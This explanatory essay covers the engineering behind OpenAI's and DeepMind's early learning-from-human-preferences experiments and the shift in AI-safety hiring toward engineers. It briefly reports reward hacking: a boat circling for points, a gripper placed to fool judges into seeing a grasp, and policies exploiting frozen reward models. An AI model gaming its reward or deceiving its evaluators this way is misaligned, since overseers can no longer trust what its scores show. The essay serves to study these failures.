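# Engineering in the early preference-learning experiments and the demand for engineers in AI safety, 2017 to 2026

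## Learning from human preferences and the work it takes to run

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People are shown two outputs at a time and pick the better one. A separate neural network learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to produce outputs that this network scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, developed the modern form of the method in three experiments between 2017 and 2020. The first, run with the London laboratory DeepMind, trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. The second trained GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text it gets, and the third trained larger language models to write summaries.

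The people who ran these experiments worked on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm their makers did not intend. Over roughly the same years, organizations in the field began to compete for strong engineers as well as researchers with doctorates, and the career advisers who direct people to those organizations changed their advice. The experiments are one plausible cause of the change because they took a lot of engineering. Other plausible causes are GPT-3, the far larger language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, and the general growth of machine learning.

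### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error. Leike (2016), in *AI safety syllabus*, a reading guide for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes it as learning to act in an unknown environment, guided only by a number that indicates how well the program is currently doing. This number is called the reward. The policy is the part that learns, here a neural network that takes in the current situation and outputs an action. It starts by acting at random, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely.

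Someone has to specify the reward, usually by writing a formula. This is easy for chess or Go, since a short script can check who has won. In a July 2017 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, OpenAI safety researcher Dario Amodei argued that it is harder for tasks like holding a conversation. A formula simple enough to write leaves out most of what people care about in a conversation, he said, and one long enough to cover it will probably contain a mistake.

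A reward can produce the wrong behavior even when the goal is simple. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Amodei described training a policy on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. They had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the policy steered its boat into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward through behavior that the designer did not want. Designers often add small rewards along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) pointed out in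 2020 that these additions can change which behavior is best, unless they have a particular mathematical form.

A backflip shows the same difficulty in a task with no score at all. Take Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. What number should it earn at each instant of a flip? The OpenAI researchers spent two hours on the question, as they recount in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), and arrived at this:

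reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

Here backroll is the speed of backward rotation, height is how far the body is off the ground, vel_act measures how hard the joints push in the direction they are moving, and backslide is backward speed. The robot learned to flip, but the formula has no term for a clean landing, and the researchers found the result "a lot less elegant" than a flip they had trained by having a person only watch and choose. This is weak evidence that choosing works better than writing formulas in general, because it covers only one trick and the judges invented the competing method. It does show why the method is appealing, since almost anyone can recognize a good backflip but very few people could write that line of code.

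### From a choice between clips to a score

In the other route, a person sees two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that is closer to a backflip. The person does not have to define a backflip or say how much better one clip is. In the first of the three experiments, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons over scores mainly because people found consistent comparisons much easier to give than consistent scores. For example, someone who gives an early, flailing jump six out of ten has little room left for higher scores when the robot improves.

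RL still needs a number, however, so the choices have to become scores. That is the task of the reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to every moment of a clip and adds the numbers up. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If clip A has score a and clip B has score b, then

probability that the person prefers A = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

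where exp(a) is the constant 2.718 raised to the power a. Suppose the reward model gives clip A, in which the robot turns most of the way over, a score of 2, and gives clip B, in which it topples backward, a score of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) comes to 0.73. The model predicts that the person will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Equal scores would give 50 percent, and a gap of three points would give 95 percent. Only the gap matters: scores of 102 and 101 also give 73 percent. Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

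The software trains the reward model by comparing its predictions with people's choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the person picks A in the example, the penalty is 0.31, and training slightly raises A's score and lowers B's. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction by much more. Over hundreds of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best fit all the choices.

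The formula assumes that a single scale can explain every choice. If one person judges a backflip by its height and another by its landing, the reward model learns a compromise that may suit neither.

### The loop

RLHF combines these parts in three jobs. The first is to produce outputs, which the policy does by moving the robot in the simulator while software records clips. The second is to collect judgments by showing a person pairs of clips and storing the answers. The third is to train the reward model on the stored answers and to train the policy by RL to raise the reward model's score. The improved policy then produces new clips, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues ran all three jobs at the same time, continually passing clips, answers and updated reward models from one process to the next.

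For the backflip, the person made about 900 choices in under an hour, while the policy practiced for about 70 simulated hours, which ran much faster than real time. A reward model is useful because no one could watch and grade all of this practice. The model learns from the small part that a person has seen and can then score all of it.

Little in the loop is specific to robots. In 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, applied it to language models. The models wrote summaries, and people compared two summaries of the same text. The motive was also the same. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference data as a stand-in for a goal that nobody can write down precisely.

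A stand-in can also mislead. In another of OpenAI's early tests, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people judging the clips rewarded the apparent grasp. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the judges estimate depth, which required no change to the learning algorithm.

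### What engineers do in it

Several kinds of engineering go into the loop, in proportions that vary from one project to the next.

Distributed software keeps the jobs running at the same time. A simulator produces clips quickly, a person needs several seconds to answer, and the networks train at different speeds, often on different machines. Each part has to pass on its data without delaying the others, and a long run should survive the failure of one machine. At the largest scale, this work is a specialty. Anthropic, an AI company that Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, lists making its computing cluster "more reliable for our big jobs" among the duties in its job posting *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*.

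Numerical debugging is harder for outsiders to picture. A program that trains a neural network can run to the end without an error message and still learn nothing useful because some quantity is too large or too small. The backflip formula is a small example. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the reward model's numbers could drift anywhere, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled them to have an average of zero and a constant spread before the policy trained on them. They also tuned regularization, a penalty that discourages a network from memorizing its data, until the reward model's error on comparisons it had not trained on was between 1.1 and 1.5 times its error on those it had. When a setting like this is wrong, the robot moves badly, which may have a dozen other explanations. In the 2017 interview, Amodei spoke of "hidden knowledge" that researchers pass on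 to each other and find hard to put into papers.

Fast GPU code matters more as models grow. A GPU, or graphics processor, is a chip that does many calculations at once, and nearly all large neural networks train on GPUs. A language model writes a few letters at a time and runs the whole network for each piece, so producing the outputs for people to compare can take much of the computing time. Engineers who speed this up can run more experiments on the same machines. There was less need for this in 2017, because an Atari run fit on one rented machine with one GPU.

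Collecting judgments from labelers, the people paid to compare outputs, also requires software. It has to show them the clips, record their answers and provide a steady supply of new pairs, preferably those from which the reward model would learn most. The labelers' pace matters too. Some labelers in the 2017 experiment worked in bursts, which bunched their answers around certain stages of training, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that this hurt some of the Atari results.

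Finally, someone has to check that labelers are judging what the researchers intended. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the company asked its labelers only to make sure that summaries were accurate. The labelers preferred sentences copied whole from the article, which are always accurate, so the models learned to copy. Training code without bugs would have produced the same result from those labels. This kind of quality control requires statistics, such as measuring how often labelers agree with researchers, as well as clear instructions and patient correspondence. People may disagree about whether it counts as engineering, but in a small team it tends to fall to those who built the labeling tool.

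### Research engineers and research scientists

AI laboratories have traditionally divided their technical staff into research scientists and research engineers. The scientists mainly choose research questions and lead work on them, while the engineers mainly build and run the experiments. Google DeepMind, in a job advertisement, calls its research engineers "the bridge between ambitious research ideas and functional, large-scale systems."

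*Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (Gleave, 2020) makes a finer division, into four skills: software engineering, turning a research idea into a working machine learning model, choosing research directions, and theory. Gleave was then a doctoral student at Berkeley who had interviewed candidates for engineering posts. In Gleave's account, research engineers have a lot of the second skill and some of the first, while researchers in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, need the second and third. Both jobs therefore involve implementing models, which is also the work that the RLHF loop requires. Gleave thought a good software engineer could typically learn to implement models, although the style of work takes getting used to, whereas learning to choose research directions takes a long time and experienced colleagues.

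Job titles are therefore only a rough guide to the work people do. Anthropic has advertised a single post under both titles in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) recruit for Google DeepMind's safety team under the neutral title "member of technical staff" and expect some people to lean toward engineering and others toward science.

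### Safety research and career advice before 2018

Around 2016, AI safety was a small field, and much of its work was conceptual. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) divided the work into strategic, forecasting and technical research, with room for economists, philosophers and historians. It listed enjoyment of philosophical issues among the signs of a good fit. It recommended technical work for people who could do well in a top-20 doctoral or master's program in computer science or mathematics. It described a PhD as the natural next step, though some people could skip it.

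Leike's syllabus, from August 2016, was firmer, calling a PhD "usually a prerequisite for someone to hire you as a researcher." It advised undergraduates to favor mathematics and theoretical computer science over applied courses and to write a theoretical thesis. The reading list included machine learning and RL, as well as game theory, formal logic and complexity theory. The syllabus was for future researchers, so it cannot show that laboratories had no use for engineers, but it does show which route into the field Leike thought worth describing. He was soon to be one of the two lead names on the 2017 preference-learning paper.

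The theoretical slant reflected the work available. Amodei described the safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley and one of the oldest organizations in the field, as based on mathematics and formal logic. But even MIRI's interests were widening, and *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 MIRI talk, presented a new research agenda that assumed future AI might resemble the machine learning systems of the day.

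In June 2017, the month of the first preference-learning paper, 80,000 Hours published a career review titled *Machine Learning PhDs*. It reported a shortage of people able to do technical safety research and called the degree, which takes four to six years, potentially "excellent preparation" for that work. According to the review, research positions in universities or industry required a doctorate, but a master's degree was enough for most other industry jobs, and a doctorate was probably not worth the time for them. The review already separated researchers from engineers, but it discussed jobs without a doctorate mostly as ordinary industry careers. When 80,000 Hours introduced a podcast with Leike in March 2018, by which time he was a research scientist at DeepMind, it still outlined much the same path: a degree in mathematics and computer science, a published paper and a PhD.

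Amodei, who had just helped run the first experiment, gave more mixed advice in July 2017. He too told young students to get a PhD in machine learning, and OpenAI did much of its hiring from good doctoral programs, but it had also hired people without the degree. He recommended that anyone unsure of their fit try implementing a model from a recent paper and getting it to work quickly, because this would be "greater than 50%" of the job. He was already describing research as mostly building things three years before GPT-3.

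There were few such jobs. Amodei said three or four people at OpenAI were doing technical safety work. Many of their colleagues cared about safety in the long run but doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. Amodei had found the existing discussion too abstract to act on, and in 2016 he and several co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of questions that researchers could study in current systems. Training robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons was an attempt to answer some of those questions with a working system.

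## Robots and Atari games trained on human comparisons, 2017

Christiano and colleagues described the finished system in June 2017. They ran it on fifteen standard test tasks, eight with simulated robots and seven with Atari games. Each task comes with a reward that programmers wrote, such as the game's score. The researchers hid this reward from the policy and used it only to measure the policy's performance, so they could compare training on people's choices with ordinary RL on the same task. They also taught the system three behaviors that no existing reward describes, including the backflip.

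### Learning from a few thousand choices

RL algorithms usually work with a fixed reward, but here all three jobs in the loop ran at the same time, so the reward for a given movement could change while the policy was learning. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose algorithms that tolerate such changes. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), with 16 copies of the game running in parallel. They kept the usual settings for both, changing only the TRPO bonus that encourages varied actions. If the bonus was too small, a policy that had settled into one way of moving might explore too little after the reward changed.

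The reward model was an ensemble of three networks. The researchers trained each network on its own random sample of the stored comparisons and checked its predictions on the roughly 37 percent that the sample left out. They rescaled each network's output, then averaged the three to get the policy's reward.

The researchers also used the three networks to choose which pairs of clips to show. The software drew ten times as many pairs as it would show, had each network predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions differed most. A pair was a good candidate if the networks put the chance that the person would prefer the left clip at 90, 50 and 10 percent, but it probably wouldn't be shown if all three put the chance at 70 percent.

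People also press the wrong key. The Bradley-Terry formula makes a mistake almost impossible when one clip is much better than the other, but a tired person errs at about the same rate however obvious the answer is. The researchers therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers were random:

probability that the person prefers A = 0.9 × exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) + 0.05

The prediction now stays between 5 and 95 percent. If clip A scores ten points more than clip B and the person picks B by accident, the penalty under the plain formula is about 10, and training changes both scores sharply to fit the mistake. With the allowance, the penalty is about 3, and training hardly changes the scores because the formula already allows for some random answers.

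The system requested labels most often at the start. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. The rate of requests then fell to half after 2 million frames and to a quarter after 6 million. The Atari runs began with 500 comparisons from an untrained policy, and the rate fell to half after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. This schedule was a compromise, because the policy needed a reasonable reward model from the beginning but also fresh labels when it started doing things that no one had judged. The need for fresh labels is also why the Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000.

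In an Atari run, the person comparing clips saw only about half a percent of the policy's training. The 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contained 275,000 steps, and the policy took 50 million.

### Small fixes and plain instructions

The paper's appendix describes some of the most important changes in only a few lines. In the standard robot tasks, the simulation ends when the robot falls over. A policy that collects reward at every moment can learn from this alone to stay upright, without any human preferences. This would have made human feedback look more effective than it was. Christiano and colleagues replaced these early endings with a penalty that the policy had to discover through the reward model. In the Atari games, they stopped signaling to the policy when it had lost a life or when a game was over.

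The Atari screen also leaked information about the task because it displays the score. A reward model could have learned to read the score and ignore the play, so the researchers blacked out the score area in all seven games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. For the robots, they removed a reward penalty for using large forces at the joints, since a person watching a video cannot see force.

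Two more fixes kept training stable. The researchers trained the reward model for 200 passes over its first labels before an Atari policy began to learn, because a policy that starts by following an untrained reward model may permanently learn bad behavior. They also scaled the Atari rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05, which let them keep the settings that worked with the games' own scores.

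The contractors who did most of the labeling knew nothing about the algorithm. They signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, opened a web page and used the arrow keys to choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell." They were told to play each Atari game for five minutes first and to judge only what they saw in the clip. For Hopper, they were to prefer clips in which the robot's center moved to the right, and to use height as the tiebreaker. Answers took three to five seconds on average. The server sometimes ran out of clips, and contractors who waited more than a couple of minutes were to message a team member on Slack.

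### Results on the standard tasks

The researchers compared training on human judgments with ordinary RL on the hidden reward and with training on a synthetic labeler's judgments. The synthetic labeler was a short program that immediately picked whichever clip had earned more of the hidden reward. It cost almost nothing to use, so the researchers could repeat those runs.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
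|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Runs averaged, synthetic labels | 5 | 3 |
| Runs with human labels | 1 | 1 |

With 700 labels, training nearly matched ordinary RL on every robot task, although it was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On Ant, a many-legged robot, however, human labels did better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips of it standing upright. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. The researchers guessed that the reward model gave credit for behavior that usually comes before success, which makes success easier to find. The robot rewards were simple, though, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a less flexible method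 could have learned them.

Results on Atari were more mixed. Policies trained on synthetic labels matched or came close to ordinary RL in BeamRider and Pong. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved but did not match it. Human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often gave results similar to those of synthetic runs that used 40 percent fewer labels. In Enduro, policies trained on human labels did better than ordinary RL with a similar algorithm. A policy acting at random rarely passes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from, but the labelers rewarded any progress toward passing.

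Qbert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colors, and the policy trained on human labels never learned to clear the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by the same two laboratories, gives this some support. Over 25 steps, a reward model trained on human labels missed distinctions such as whether the policy had covered one block or two. Over 1,000 steps it tracked the score well, so the problem may not be a serious obstacle. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the original work, stated more bluntly than the paper that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, Qbert and Breakout.

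The broad finding, that a few hours of human choices can train a policy on most of these tasks, rests on fifteen tasks and is fairly secure. The finer comparisons between human and synthetic labels are not secure, because there was only one human run per task and RL results vary a lot with the random seed. A human curve slightly below a synthetic one could be due to chance. One of the researchers also labeled two of the eight robot tasks because time was short. Ibarz and colleagues later compared human and synthetic labels on nine games, again with contractors, and found similar performance in most of them. Human labels did clearly worse in three and better in one.

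The invented behaviors have no score, so the only evidence for them is video. Besides the backflip, the researchers trained a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, using 800 comparisons in under an hour. They used about 1,300 comparisons to train an Enduro policy to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the examples do not show that a contractor could have taught the same behaviors.

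### What happened when labeling stopped early

Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered, using only synthetic labels. Choosing questions by disagreement led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing them at random. Replacing comparisons with numerical scores hurt performance on the robot tasks but made no consistent difference on Atari. With single frames instead of clips, training the robots would have required many more labels.

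The most influential result came from gathering all the labels at the beginning. The reward model then received no new information while the policy trained, and the policy often did badly. In Pong, a version of table tennis, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

A reward model is accurate only for behavior that resembles its training data. Early labels cover clumsy play. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model still scores them. Leike explained in a podcast that neural networks are bad at recognizing unfamiliar inputs and "still give very confident answers" (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). If one of those scores is too high, RL will find the behavior that produced it and train the policy to repeat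 it. New labels fix the error because people soon see the strange behavior and reject it.

Christiano and colleagues concluded from this that human feedback generally has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically." They recommended online data collection, in which people label the current policy's behavior while it trains. Applying this finding took engineering, because people, a web server and a training run had to work together for hours. When OpenAI moved on to GPT-2 in 2019, it built another system for live labeling.

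Later work supports the warning about fixed reward models. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and used them to train new policies from scratch. The reward models had been trained on up to 6,800 labels spread across training, so they did not lack data on skilled play. The new policies did not do significantly better than policies trained with live labels in any of the nine games, and they did much worse in three, where the predicted reward rose steeply while the actual score fell. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the labels had stopped.

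A policy may perform well even if its reward model is poor. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues trained reward models for Half-Cheetah with synthetic labels, then used each one to train a new policy from scratch. The more the original policy trained between rounds of labeling, the better it performed and the worse the new policies did. They suspect that the labels had become concentrated on good behavior, so the reward model gave little useful guidance to an untrained policy. They did not find the same trend in a much simpler environment. Their result suggests that continuous labeling works partly by correcting the reward model on the current policy's behavior, and may never produce a reward model that is reliable for all behavior.

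However, the 2017 ablation only compared collecting all the labels at the beginning with collecting them in a steady stream. Christiano and colleagues did not test a few large batches, each taken from a newer policy. Their experiment therefore shows that new labels are needed as the policy changes, but not that people must provide them while it trains.

### What a run cost

The joint OpenAI and DeepMind project needed little hardware. Christiano and colleagues give the figures in a footnote. Each Atari run used one rented virtual machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 GPU, at about $700 a month. Training took about a day, so the computing cost was around $25. Five thousand labels took about five hours of a person's time, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. At those prices, one run with human labels on each of the seven games would cost less than $450 in total.

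The footnote omits failed runs, repeated runs with synthetic labels and the researchers' salaries, and its use of the minimum wage is an assumption. Even so, a full project would have to cost many times more to count as large by the field's standards. Google Research estimates in *Reducing the Computational Cost of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research* that a convincing test of an RL program called Rainbow takes about 34,200 GPU hours, or 1,425 days on one graphics processor, for five runs on each of 57 Atari games. In 2018 OpenAI was training a program for the video game Dota 2 on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores.

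The networks were small too. The robots' reward model had two layers of 64 units, and the Atari one had four image-processing layers and one layer of 64 units. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit, since computing already cost about as much as labeling.

In August 2017, OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* announced RL-Teacher, an open-source version of the system. It included a reward model, sample RL programs and a web page for labeling. OpenAI put the total at under 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the RL programs.

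Although *rl-teacher* is a short program, it can be awkward to run. According to its documentation, users need to set up a web application, a server for videos and an account for storing clips in Google's cloud. A server without a monitor also needs software that imitates a display, because the simulator has to draw the robot before a person can judge it. When everything runs on one laptop, the simulator keeps taking over the active window. Training pauses until the user has answered the first batch of comparisons, 175 in the documentation's example. Max Harms wrote large parts of this system, and the acknowledgments credit Catherine Olsson with "immensely improving the documentation and usability."

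### A rebuild by one person

Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the experiment as a side project and kept notes on what went wrong. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Rahtz reports that the project took about eight months, compared with an estimate of three that was meant to be pessimistic. Other commitments caused some of the delay. Renting computers cost about $850. The work used 442 GPU hours and thousands of CPU hours, as well as free computing time on a university cluster.

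Most of the working hours went into debugging. Getting the program to work in a supposedly simple environment, where the policy had to move a dot to the middle of a square, took four times as long as writing the first version. The worst bug took a couple of months to find. The program fed screen images to both the policy and the reward model, but Rahtz had forgotten to rescale the images for the reward model. The mistake was hard to notice because the reward model still predicted choices accurately. Rahtz then happened to give the networks the difference between successive frames, which improved training a lot, and found the bug by asking why. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the constant background, which had been swamping everything else.

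Another bug involved the reward model's use of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent memorization. Both clips in a pair should have passed through the same reduced network, but in Rahtz's code they did not. Fixing this stopped the policy from learning at all, while the reward model's accuracy looked exactly the same. Near the end, Rahtz reran the dot task three times with settings that had worked before, and only one run succeeded. From then on every test needed several runs, and a single run of Pong took about ten hours. Rahtz became more productive by running fewer experiments and thinking for longer before each one.

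The other difficulty was coordination, and Rahtz describes where it arose in notes on the published code. The policy should never wait for the person, so it passes on a clip only when the queue is empty and otherwise discards it. Answers take a person's time, so the program must never lose one, and the labeling process waits until it can pass each answer on. The policy and the program that trains the reward model both need the latest version of that model, so each keeps a copy, and software sends every update from one to the other. None of this requires a large machine, but a mistake in any of the handovers can look like a policy that is merely slow to learn. For several months, Rahtz ignored a slight, gradual drop in speed that turned out to come from a bug in how the program ran several tasks at once.

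The rebuilt system worked without several features of the original. Rahtz used one network instead of three, chose clips at random, asked for comparisons at a constant rate and left out the allowance for labeler error, unsure how to add it in a way that would affect training. The system still learned Pong from synthetic labels and learned to stay level with other cars in Enduro from human labels. The Enduro run took about two and a half hours on a machine with eight processors and a GPU, limited mainly by labeling speed. Ibarz and colleagues also stopped choosing clips by disagreement, which did no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates. The refinements to the algorithm seem to have mattered less than correct scaling and a working loop, but Rahtz tested only two Atari games and one toy task, so the missing features may matter elsewhere.

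Some of this trouble has little to do with human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, a study of reproducibility, calls reproducing leading results "seldom straightforward" because both the test environments and the methods introduce randomness. A team training robots or game-playing agents with an ordinary reward would have needed many of the same debugging skills. The preference-learning project added a person and a second network that changed during training, so a failed run had more possible causes for engineers to check.

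Rahtz had taken on the project to become a better researcher, but became a much better machine learning engineer and improved little at choosing research ideas. DeepMind similarly divided the work between engineering and research. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, nine months after the experiment came out, Leike described research engineers there as "really, really good at implementing models, and tweaking them and making them work." But he said the worst shortage in hiring was of people with doctorates in machine learning.

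## OpenAI's safety team hires engineers and career advice follows, 2018

In July 2017, a month after the robot and Atari paper, OpenAI's safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks, Amodei told 80,000 Hours. Daniel Ziegler joined in May 2018 as the team's first research engineer. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), published on November 2, is a long interview with Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, a former OpenAI software engineer who was working at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. It was for people who could program and wanted to work on AI safety without first finishing a doctorate.

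OpenAI's safety team was already recruiting engineers in 2018, before it had published a result with a language model and more than a year before GPT-3, so neither can explain the demand for engineers. The 2017 experiment could explain it, and so could the growth of machine learning in general.

### The first engineering jobs

Ziegler said the team had about six people. He had been there for about four months, a second engineer had started two weeks earlier, and a third would start the following week. Until then, one person had typically run each safety project, sometimes with part-time help from a colleague. Now about four people were working on a single project, which applied learning from human feedback to natural language. A group of that size was new for the safety team, though larger groups of engineers at OpenAI were building the Dota 2 program and training a robotic hand.

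Ziegler described the 2017 tasks as toys, since nobody needs a robot that does backflips. Applying the method to language would bring it closer to useful work, and language models were starting to write reasonable text. He said the project was still simple and had produced nothing groundbreaking, but starting early would leave more time to make it work.

The team had also just opened a position for a general software engineer, with no machine learning experience needed. Ziegler named three tasks for this person: making a website to collect training data from people, speeding up parts of the machine learning workflow, and managing the team's experiments. The website was a successor to the page on which contractors had compared clips in 2017, but the team now wanted to hire someone for such work. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Research*, a more recent job advertisement, describes a Human Data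 engineering team that builds systems for gathering feedback.

Research engineers like Ziegler had a different job and a harder interview that required them to write machine learning code. Ziegler spent most of his ten-hour days programming, running experiments with different settings, and fixing problems that showed up in the results. He tried to keep two projects going so he could work on one while experiments ran for the other.

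### The case for engineers

Ziegler estimated that perhaps 75 percent of a machine learning researcher's work is the same as an engineer's: implementing models, running experiments, tuning them and fixing bugs. Researchers also have to follow the literature closely and come up with new directions. If he was right, someone without a researcher's training could do much of a researcher's work. Amodei, who led the team, had said a year earlier that implementing models was more than half of the job. Neither figure comes from time records, and two members of one small team may share the same impressions. Ziegler also attributed the overlap to how empirical machine learning was at the time, which would have been equally true at laboratories that did no preference learning.

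Ziegler also had a more specific reason to think his job was valuable, which was that he took on work that Christiano and another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, would otherwise have done, giving them more time to think about concepts. Christiano was developing a scheme called amplification, for questions too hard for one person to answer well. Suppose someone has ten minutes to judge a plan for a city's transit system. They can pass smaller questions, such as what it would cost and what the economic benefit would be, to other people, who also get ten minutes each and can pass on questions of their own. Machine learning systems would then learn to imitate the people, and eventually to predict the answer that the whole process would give. Irving was working on a related scheme based on debate. Both schemes needed a lot of thought, but they also needed prototypes, which Ziegler could build, because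 only experiments could show which parts of a scheme mattered in practice.

Wiblin also asked Ziegler what would have happened if OpenAI had not been able to hire him. This matters to a career adviser because taking a job adds little if the next applicant would have done it almost as well. Ziegler thought the team would have had one research engineer fewer for at least half a year, which implies that it was short of suitable candidates and would have hired more if it had found them. This is a rough guess by someone judging his own value to the team, and he expected the answer to change as the team reached more applicants. He also thought that people with their own research agenda were probably even harder to replace than engineers.

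Olsson agreed that some teams could put software engineers to work immediately, but only on certain kinds of problem. She used the term "paradigm", borrowed from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, for a field whose researchers agree on its questions, its tools and what counts as progress. Her own field, adversarial examples, had a paradigm. Researchers there make tiny changes to an image that cause a program to mislabel it, and then look for defenses. A competent engineer could contribute a new attack or defense without first working out what to study. Other safety questions had no paradigm, and adding engineers would not produce one. Those questions needed open-ended research, which Olsson considered a very different kind of work.

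By this standard, preference learning was ready for engineers by 2018. The 2017 experiment had produced a working loop and a list of known failures, and the next step was to make the loop work on a harder task. Not every part of AI safety was ready, and Olsson objected to treating "AI safety" as one field. The mathematics of decision-making, which some MIRI researchers studied, has almost nothing in common with training a neural network on human feedback.

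Olsson also pointed to shortages that hiring engineers would not fix. Her team at Google had plenty of work for newcomers, but too few experienced people with time to train them. She got the impression from Amodei that OpenAI could use more project management. When Wiblin suggested that his division of jobs into engineers and scientists might be too simple, she proposed thinking about skills instead and named nearly the same four that Gleave listed two years later.

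### Six weeks of practice

Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT, where he worked on proving mathematically that a file system would never lose data. Stanford admitted him to a doctoral program in machine learning although he had almost no experience in it. He took leave after two weeks, partly because he had a lot to catch up on and partly because he had no research plan he believed in. As an engineer, he could join a team whose plan he already found promising.

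In January 2018 Ziegler asked Amodei how to prepare for a job on the safety team. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 important deep RL papers compiled by Josh Achiam, a researcher on the team. Ziegler and a housemate read 20 to 30 of them in about six weeks and wrote their own versions of a handful of the algorithms, spending two to ten days on each. One was A2C, which Christiano and colleagues had used for the Atari games. Another was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI later used in both of its language-model experiments.

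Their version of PPO did much worse on Atari than the one OpenAI had published. They compared the two programs and found that small differences in how each prepared the screen images, such as converting them to gray and combining successive frames, affected the score more than real bugs did. They spent a week on one bug, which kept PPO's optional bonus for varied actions from having any effect. They eventually turned the bonus up as far as it would go, saw no change, and traced the problem to a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, that did not pass on part of the training signal. Rahtz had spent months on similar debugging while rebuilding the 2017 experiment.

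Wiblin contrasted these six weeks with the four to seven years that a doctorate might have taken. This somewhat overstates the advantage of the shorter route, because the doctorate would not have been all preparation. Ziegler had hoped to do useful safety research during it. A doctorate also teaches people to choose research questions, which he still wanted to learn. But both he and Olsson thought they were learning more in their jobs than they would have as doctoral students.

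### Olsson's guide

Olsson set out this advice as steps in 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), which accompanied the interview. Candidates needed a bachelor's degree in a technical subject or similar experience, an interest in AI safety, and enough skill to pass a software engineering interview at Google. They usually also had to be willing to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Olsson wrote that people who met these conditions might be ready to apply immediately for jobs that required no machine learning.

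For the other jobs, she recommended a few months of study. Olsson advised readers to learn the basics from an online course, choose one area of machine learning, read a few dozen of its main papers and reimplement the algorithms those papers relied on most. She expected this to take at least 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. The algorithms did not have to be new or related to safety. She suggested that readers use Rahtz's account of the rebuild to find out whether they would like the work. She also urged them to send their plan to the team they hoped to join before they began, because in her experience people often started on long reading lists that no employer expected them to finish.

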